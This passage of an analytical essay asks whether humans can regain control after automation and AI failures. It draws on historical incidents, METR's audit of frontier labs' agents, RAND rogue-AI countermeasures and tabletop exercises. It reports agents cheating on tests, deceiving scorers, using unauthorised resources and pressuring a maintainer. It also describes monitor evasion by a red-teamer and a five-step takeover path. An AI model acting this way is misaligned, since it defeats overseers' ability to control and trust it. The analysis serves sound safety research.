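The unaided rate fell by about a fifth, or 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less attentive and less motivated when they work without them.

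Critics pointed out that nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, so something else might have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and that tired doctors might find fewer growths. Others doubted that three months was long enough for experts to lose a skill they had practised for decades. The last row of the table partly supports these objections, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. AI is unlikely to have made the doctors worse while they were using it, so busier clinics or healthier patients may account for part of the fall.

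The study also did not follow the doctors after they stopped using the AI for good. If a few weeks of unaided work restored their detection rate, the loss would be small and temporary. The more serious worry is that students who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, which a study of experienced doctors cannot test.

### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

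Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

It is hard to know how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources. But his superiors would have had little time to check, and relations between the two countries were unusually bad that year.

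What protected people was a small amount of delay and a person who had both independent information and a reason to doubt the machine.

### The cases against the three tests

| Case | Time to stop the process | Time to repair the damage | Power to decide | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes for the main fall | About 23 more minutes for most prices | Kept | Losses on trades that exchanges did not cancel |
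| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | The firm merged within a year | Kept | More than $460 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days | Kept, though many services stopped | Cancelled journeys, delayed care, lost business |
| Morris worm, 1988 | About a day to find repairs | Days, up to a week | Kept | Working time |
| Conficker, 2008 | Not finished after six years | Not finished after six years | Mostly kept; the authors lost command of the worm | Time and money spent on cleaning |
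| NotPetya, 2017 | Too fast to stop in most networks it entered | Ten days for Maersk's computers | Kept, through work by hand | Data without backups, and billions of dollars |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | More than four years | Compensation still under negotiation in 2025 | Kept by ministers, who did not use it | Lives and health |
| AI in colonoscopy, 2021–22 | Immediate, by switching it off | Unknown | Possibly weakened | Perhaps some missed growths |
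| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Nothing to repair | Kept | Nothing |

Repairing the harm usually took much longer than stopping the process, and some harm remained in almost every case. But people did not clearly lose the power to decide in any of these cases. Whether they did is in doubt only in the case that involved modern AI, where the evidence is weak.

The speed of a failure was a poor guide to how permanent it was. Prices recovered from the flash crash within the hour, but Knight never got back the money it lost in 45 minutes. It mattered more whether somebody owned the faulty system and wanted to stop it. Knight's managers wanted to stop theirs as soon as they understood what was happening. Conficker had no responsible owner, and the Australian government, which ran Robodebt, did not want to stop it.

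### How far the comparison carries to AI

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks that AI will make accidents like these a regular part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can respond. Knight's forgotten function and reused switch illustrate both features.

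AI agents act quickly and add more unpredictable parts to already complex systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" even at careful organisations. He has previously described plausible accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe, though he warns that many of them together could cancel out much of AI's benefits. The older cases fit that range and give some reason to expect that most such accidents will be expensive but recoverable.

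The comparison is weakest for AI systems that might respond to attempts to stop them, because none of the older systems adapted in this way. Knight's server did not move its trading elsewhere when staff intervened, and the Morris worm's only defence was a fixed rule its author had written in advance. When defenders blocked Conficker's addresses, its creators had to write a new version. An AI worm that works out a separate attack for each machine might make such changes without human help. In OpenAI's failed clean-up in July 2026, agents in a separate test picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind. This is a small sign that recovery could be harder when an AI system can use whatever the clean-up misses.

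Recovery also relied on people and tools outside the failed system. Maersk's staff could work manually, exchanges could cancel trades, and Petrov could look at ground radar. If the same AI model ran the shipping, the bookings and the backup plans, one failure could disable all of them. Organisations can avoid this by keeping separate systems and practising how to work without the AI, but the savings from automation give them a reason not to.

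The historical record is a biased sample, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. American warning systems also gave false alarms of a Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980. If each of these alarms and Petrov's had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 73% chance of avoiding war all three times (0.9^3). The peaceful outcome therefore cannot show whether the risk from each alarm was 10% or 0.1%.

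This bias is severe only for disasters that leave no one to describe them. A permanent collapse with survivors would appear in the record, and automation has not caused one in about 80 years of electronic computing. That is only somewhat reassuring, because even if the annual chance of such a collapse had been 3.7%, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 80 years (0.963^80). Societies also depended on computers far less for most of that time than they do now.

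Slow losses can also go unrecorded because nobody challenges them. Robodebt is in the table because victims complained, lawyers sued and a new government ordered an inquiry. If an institution gradually hands its decisions to software and nobody tries to take them back, there is no failure to investigate and no recovery time to measure.

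## Outside audits and expert forecasts

Auditors can look for weaknesses before anything has failed, and forecasters can consider disasters that have never happened. However, their conclusions depend heavily on their own judgement.

### An audit of four AI companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they act, and told it how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, considers whether those agents could have started a rogue deployment and kept it running.

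METR divided the question into means (what the agents can do), motive (whether they would try something harmful) and opportunity (whether they would get past the company's safeguards). Nobody can judge opportunity by testing a model alone, because it depends on how well the company protects its computers.

The agents' abilities were impressive but uneven. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test relevant to Karnofsky's expectation that AI copies could pay for their own hardware. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four attempts.

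David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He wrote 16 effective plans for getting past the company's monitoring and 16 ineffective ones, and Anthropic's best internal models performed close to chance at telling them apart. The test was too small to rule out some skill. Someone who guessed on all 32 plans would get between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time, and a model that could judge 65% of such plans correctly would score in that range more than half the time. But the result fits the agents' other mistakes, such as disguising suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more.

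For evidence of motive, METR collected 44 incidents from companies' public documents, their private reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular AI model through an account, but the account had no credit left, so it found someone online offering a different model for free and used that.

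METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, which supports Grace's doubts about power-seeking. But a rogue deployment doesn't need a power-seeking agent, because an agent that is short of computing power has a reason to take more of it even if its only goal is to finish its task.

As for opportunity, Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. However, he planned in private, and the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes as they read a model's reasoning. He expected a hostile model to last a few days, or weeks at most, before being caught, because serious sabotage takes many separate actions. He thought Anthropic could then find and undo most of the damage.

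That protection works only while people can follow what models write. METR found that the best models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told a US Senate hearing in September that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form that people could not fully understand (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

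METR's overall conclusion depends on how hard the company tries to find and stop the agents:

| What the company does | METR's judgement of agents in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight | They could plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
| An active investigation | They could not hide a deployment of significant size |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | They could not keep the deployment running |

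According to 80,000 Hours, the gap that Rein found at Anthropic would have supplied enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model. Running nonstop for two weeks, one copy would work 336 hours, about as many as an employee works in two months. It might seriously damage the company in that time, but a population like the one Karnofsky describes would need millions of copies.

### What the audit could not cover

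METR let any company leave the project without public notice until that company had approved the release of private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst security had left, the published report would accurately describe four fairly safe companies and omit the other two. Outsiders can't tell whether something like this happened.

The companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to the assessment. In return it got unusually close access, and no company could veto the final report. But Rein worked inside only one of the four companies, so the evidence about monitoring at the others comes largely from what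 they told METR.

The audit also left out indirect ways that AI could undermine human control. Hubinger's saboteur, which distorts a company's safety research while doing its assigned work, doesn't need a rogue deployment. The example of the forty hospitals whose pharmacists have stopped reading the orders doesn't involve one either. METR's finding is therefore evidence about one kind of active loss of control, but it provides very little evidence about passive loss of control or robustness failures.

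Events in July partly supported METR's conclusion, since OpenAI was able to shut down its agents once it decided to. But OpenAI had let them keep running after the alarm in June, whereas the second row of the table assumes that investigators take such warnings seriously.

METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to remove within months and tentatively planned to repeat the audit in late 2026, but it had not published a second one by early December. Its website lists later work, including narrower assessments of single companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is "relatively lightweight" by its own description. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal account of its risks, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, though it removed nothing.

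In its more thorough November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the most recent reassurance from an outside auditor, but it covers only one company, and the models were almost four months old when it appeared.

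### Halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing Karnofsky adapted, helped lead the May audit and was one of the three people who investigated the July attack. At the end of August she wrote, in a personal capacity, that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the remark at length.

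Cotra was measuring how the agents behaved. Six months earlier, a typical incident involved one agent altering a test so that it would pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days on ambitious schemes to deceive a scoring program. Another change of that size, she argued, could motivate agents to set up a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and she thought they would probably be able to do so within six months, which means by about the end of February 2027. She did not say that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening or would come within six months. Her path to one has several more steps:

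1. Agents gain the access they need to launch other agents that no employee knows about.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
3. They recruit each new model that the company trains, or tamper with its training data so that it will side with them.
4. The company hands them more and more of its work, while governments and armed forces come to depend on its models.
5. The agents use that dependence to seize power.

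The first two steps might need only limited AI. The last two need much more capable models, so in Cotra's account, as in Hubinger's and Christiano's, limited AI could start a disaster that a later system completes. Each step gives people a chance to intervene. If the agents had a 50% chance of completing each of the five steps, they would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The agents' true odds might be better, since weakening the monitors makes every later step easier.

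In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said the six-month forecast holds "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture" of the companies, but that she lacked the expertise and visibility to judge that fully. Rao's *walter mitty effects in ai incident* describes sceptics who blame the July attack on ordinary security lapses. They could cite Cotra's condition, because a company can correct such lapses if it wants to.

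A more serious objection is that the agents have become more cooperative and ambitious, but no better at the skills needed to live undetected inside a company for months. Those skills are stealth and a good understanding of the staff, which METR found weakest in May. When the July agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, they were so conspicuous that they set off an alarm. More cooperation and ambition would not help agents much with staying hidden, and could make a group of them easier to notice.

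Cotra thinks the agents' situation explains the clumsiness. She expects they would have studied people just as thoroughly if the research paper about ExploitGym had described human reviewers instead of an automatic scorer, since the same models can discuss a user's family problems with some insight. She may be right, but Rein's test suggests otherwise. It explicitly gave the models the problem of evading a company's monitoring, and they still could not pick out the good plans. Models from early 2026 may have been worse at this than their successors.

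Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, pointed to programs that METR had not seen in its audit. The agents had built them across 11 machines on Hugging Face's systems. The programs restarted themselves when deleted, and the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. Patel thought it possible that agents had also set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, but he doubted it because, as Platformer quotes him, "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is a weak reason, because the deployment Cotra fears would not draw attention.

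For the same reason, a calm February would not prove her wrong. The companies could settle more of the dispute by repeating Rein's exercise with a current model in his place and seeing how long it lasted.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Cotra gives no probabilities for harm of different sizes. The best-known attempt to estimate them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions about politics and economics. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised them, but months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

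The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. These were the median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
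| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |

If every extinction begins as a catastrophe of this kind, the superforecasters' figures imply that humanity would survive about 82% of AI catastrophes (1 − 0.38 ÷ 2.13), and the experts' figures 75%. The two groups disagreed much more about how likely an AI catastrophe was than about whether humanity would survive one. Both were far more confident that humanity would survive a nuclear catastrophe, at 98% and 93%. Presumably they thought a nuclear war would end when the missiles ran out, whereas a hostile AI might keep looking for survivors. These ratios are rough, because each compares the medians of two separate questions and may not match what any single forecaster believed.

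The tournament's figures also do not show whether the survivors of an AI catastrophe would recover. They might rebuild, or they might live under the control of the system that caused it. The figures also leave out most of the harm that limited AI seems likely to do. The threshold for a catastrophe is the death of ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, so an AI failure that shut down a country's hospitals and power for weeks would not come close to counting.

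Later surveys have asked different questions. In 2023 a team led by Grace surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those it contacted. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Unlike the tournament, the survey included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. But it combined these with extinction in one question, so the answers can't be used to compute a ratio.

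The Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. The median probability given for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe falls in human welfare as well as mass death, the answers were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

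A 2025 study by the same institute comes closest to forecasting a disaster that limited AI could help cause and humanity would survive. Biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised this to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, which one model had already done on the relevant test. Over ten years, that would raise the chance from about 3% to 14%. With stronger safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, they expected the yearly figure to fall back to 0.4%. The forecast concerns deliberate misuse, so it belongs to neither of the two pathways, but it shows that experts can consider a risk serious and still expect precautions to remove most of it.

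The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find it implausible and others think it likely. They judged that AI in February lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which agrees with METR's finding about the same period. They also warned that models were getting better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

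### How much the experts' numbers are worth

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so the only way to check their accuracy is on nearer events. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to treat their 2022 estimates of its dangers as out of date. This result does not show which group's estimate of extinction risk was closer, since people who did better on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried.

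The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. Some of the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that a failure to control AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for the same outcome from AI in general, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. In another experiment, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 5% among members of the public who answered in percentages, and one in 30 million among those who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds.

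Expert forecasts also depend on who gets asked. People who think AI might end the world are more likely to make a career of studying it, and they influence one another's views. Cotra worked on METR's audit and on the July investigation, so her forecast adds less to them than one from someone who worked on neither.

At the hearing that Liu reported, Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", while Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos said that AI was mostly making familiar attacks faster and easier. One of his examples was an attempted break-in at a water company in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the company had changed its default passwords and the attack failed.

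In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and says that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. For now, METR's narrow finding deserves more weight than the long-range percentages because it rests on tests that other people could repeat.

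Forecasters could also answer narrower questions about reversal, which these surveys hardly cover. If AI agents start a rogue deployment at a large AI company, will the company have shut down every copy within 30 days? Will it have replaced every stolen password within three months? If a national benefits office withdraws an AI system after a serious failure, will people be deciding its claims a year later? Some of these questions might never be settled, because the triggering event might not happen. But a forecaster who answered 90% to the first and 30% to the last would be more worried about returning work to people than about shutting down rogue copies, and an estimate of deaths wouldn't show that.

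## Exercises and feasibility studies on stopping escaped AI

If AI agents spread beyond the company where they started, somebody would need the means to stop them and the authority to act. Researchers have worked out on paper what extreme measures would achieve and what they would destroy. They have also used tabletop exercises to study the decisions involved, with officials and experts responding to an invented crisis as it unfolds.

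### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world. All three are measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

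The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion creates sudden high voltages in wires, which can burn out attached electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts across the same wire. Vermeer thinks large computing centres may be especially well shielded.

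The pulse from one explosion would also exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

Long cables pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the power grid might be damaged more than the computers. People could lose electricity, water and communications while much of the AI's hardware survived. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be workable.

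Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and many are abroad.
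- **The directory.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find other routes.

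Any of these would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. None would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, and people would have to search those machines without using the internet.

The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter under tight human control might lose to a rogue AI without such limits, and removing the hunter's limits might turn it into a second rogue AI.

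In 2003 somebody released a much simpler program for hunting other software, a worm called Welchia. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used. But its search for machines produced so much traffic that it clogged the networks it was supposed to help.

### What changes if the AI is weaker

Vermeer assumes an AI that controls important systems, can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and threatens humanity on a large scale. Limited AI probably couldn't survive without people, since it would need them to run power stations and replace broken parts. The table separates the problems that would remain with limited AI from those that only a more capable AI would pose.

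| Response | Problems whatever the AI's ability | Problems that assume a strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Shielded buildings, the number of warheads, nuclear retaliation, loss of the power grid | The AI recovers faster than people, using shielded robots or backups |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Control over foreign companies, loss of essential services | The AI sets up new routes through smaller networks |
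| Shutting down the directory | Stored copies, loss of essential services | Hardly any |
| Cutting exchanges and cables | Too many connections to cut them all | The AI makes good use of the slow connections that remain |
| Specialised AI | Damage to healthy machines, difficulty recalling it | The AI outwits any tool that people can safely control |

The directory's last entry differs from the account given by Vermeer, who suggests that a clever AI could use numerical addresses instead of website names. This wouldn't require cleverness, since the Code Red worm of 2001 found computers to infect by trying numerical addresses at random.

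Most of the objections to the pulse and the internet shutdown therefore still apply when the escaped AI is limited, and there would be less reason to accept the damage from either. The objections to hunting it with specialised AI are weaker, because people could keep the hunting AI under tight control and still expect it to beat a clumsy opponent. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested, for instance, did nothing to hide itself.

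Weaker AI also gives people better targets. For instance, a supplier can cut off an agent's access to its model, which does far less damage than shutting down the internet. Large populations of AI copies also need a lot of electricity. The ten million copies in the earlier calculation would run on a million chips. At about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Vermeer notes that if authorities could identify specific targets, they might cut the power to a group of data centres instead of using a pulse.

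Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down one site would not stop them. That is less of a problem while one company controls all the copies. It becomes serious if copies run on other people's machines, especially if small models become able to keep themselves running on household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

Gruetzemacher therefore sorts hostile systems by both how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves. A very capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few computers that people can find, so there may be a short time in which to stop it. A "swarm" of unsophisticated agents spread across cloud services and consumer devices may be much harder to remove because, although each copy is easier to defeat, people may not find them all.

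### Smaller measures and what they cost

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt one data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict wider infrastructure, for example by closing a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 measures shut down power or industry over large areas and would probably harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies. For limited AI, people would hope to need only Class 0 measures, which are much like those a company takes against a human hacker.

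Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run 60 pumping stations and finds unauthorised copies of the agent on its office computers. It might first isolate its networks by cutting the links between the office, the pumps and the internet. This would stop the copies in the office from reaching the pumps, but it would also stop engineers from operating the pumps from the control room, as they normally do.

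The company can also revoke credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the copies might use. This disrupts little else if every agent has its own key, but if the agent shares a login with the billing software and twenty engineers, cancelling it locks them all out. Pistillo (2026) discusses a proposal to reduce such problems in high-stakes uses by restricting in advance what an AI system can reach and what it is permitted to do.

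Next, the company asks the model's supplier to stop serving the copies. If the supplier cannot tell them from legitimate agents, it may have to suspend the model for all its customers. Hospitals and banks that use the model would lose it at the same time, so the supplier would be deliberately causing a correlated failure to stop the copies.

Restoring the computers from backups removes the copies only if the backups are older than the break-in. If the copies have been there for ten days, a company that keeps seven daily backups has no clean backup. A company that keeps thirty has a clean one, but restoring it loses ten days of meter readings and customer records. The company must also change every key before it reconnects anything, or it may repeat OpenAI's failed clean-up of July 2026.

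Meanwhile, the company has to keep the water running. If each of the 60 stations needs three half-hour visits a day, including travel, that is 90 hours of work, or twelve people a day on eight-hour shifts. The control room might have needed three. The company can manage for a few weeks if it still employs people who know how to work the pumps by hand, as Maersk's staff knew how to move containers.

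These measures are harder to complete against a system that plans for them. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that people are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. To be sure of preventing this, people might have to replace the hardware or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. The plan would take foresight and access to many devices, so limited AI probably can't carry it out yet.

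### Officials in an invented crisis

These measures are of little use if nobody knows which to choose or has the power to order them. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested this with a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". They ran four two-hour sessions with about 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former American government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts. The participants played a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

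In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and equipment in water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

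In the first half of the exercise, the participants couldn't establish who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, but preparing to confront China would make that cooperation very difficult.

They also did not know whether more attacks were coming, which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only selected machines. Companies own most of these machines and foreign firms made many of them, so the government would need their cooperation.

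Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second half of the exercise, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought the public should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

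Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had spread so far. Smith and colleagues had written that spread into the scenario, so the participants' pessimism is no evidence that real agents could spread as far. The confusion about China is more informative because it came from the participants and didn't depend on how clever the AI was. A real government might also depend on somebody else for the answer, as Hugging Face depended on OpenAI in July 2026.

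Other exercises exposed similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held one in April 2025 and another in June. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the April exercise, in which participants played American agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possibility.

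*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. They had no reliable way to assess the model and had to depend on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting their own mistake. The scenario concerns misuse, but a government facing a loss of control over an AI model would need the same information about it.

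The Institute for Security and Technology later wrote that its exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what AI can do. A tabletop exercise cannot establish that, because the organisers decide how the AI behaves and nobody has to find a real copy or restore a real network. Participants can discover that two departments each expect the other to order a shutdown, but not whether the shutdown would work or how a real system would react to it.

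### Deciding when to act

The European officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted thresholds agreed beforehand. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had found that AI companies' safety rules did not specify clearly when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

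*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale of warning levels. The scale uses seven signs of trouble, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
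| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, corrections fail, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

The scale also marks a point beyond which people can restore a safe state only through destructive measures. This is a useful attempt to build reversibility into a warning system, but the scale's first major test showed how hard its levels are to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, including a case in which an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. Yet it found three signs in that case, and finding three signs in one case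 is on the list for Level 4. The scale doesn't make clear whether one item on the list is enough. If a government had tied emergency powers to Level 4, its lawyers could have argued for or against using them.

The levels also depend on what people have noticed. The same analysts report that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after the Hugging Face breach and found three earlier incidents, the oldest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection still hasn't kept pace with AI's abilities.

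Gruetzemacher suggests automating some of these decisions. For accidents in which systems interact too quickly for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the pause that helped end the flash crash. If somebody tampers with a breaker, it should disconnect the AI by default. Against a hostile system, he wants people to escalate step by step and keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone.

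He also thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, because of false alarms. If a breaker had a one-in-a-million chance of tripping by mistake in any hour, a thousand data centres with one breaker each would have about nine needless shutdowns a year, which their owners could probably tolerate. A single such breaker on a country's electricity supply would have a 0.9% chance each year of causing a needless national blackout.

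Breakers offer little protection against passive loss of control. In the invented benefits office, for example, nothing happens fast enough to trip one.

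## Arguments about whether limited AI could keep control

Nobody has yet had to take a country's power supply or welfare system back from AI, so whether AI could keep control of one is still a matter for argument. Suppose limited AI has taken over some domain from people, either by seizing it or because they handed it over, and they now want it back.

### Why people might win control back

The simplest reason to expect a displacement to be brief is that limited AI can't maintain the chips and power supply it runs on. People make the chips in a few very complicated factories, and people fuel and repair the power plants. If one chip in twelve failed each year and nobody replaced any, only about 420,000 of a million chips would still work after ten years ((11/12)^10). The electricity would probably fail much sooner, after a storm or a broken pump.

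Limited AI's dependence on human labour is a good reason to think that it could not outlast people, but it does not show that such AI could not keep control over them. Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and some have kept power for generations. Dependence gives people leverage only if they can act together, just as a strike works only if enough workers join it. Those who could cut off an AI system's electricity might have to cut off a hospital too. An AI system that controlled a company's money could also keep paying the engineers, who might not mind who was paying them.

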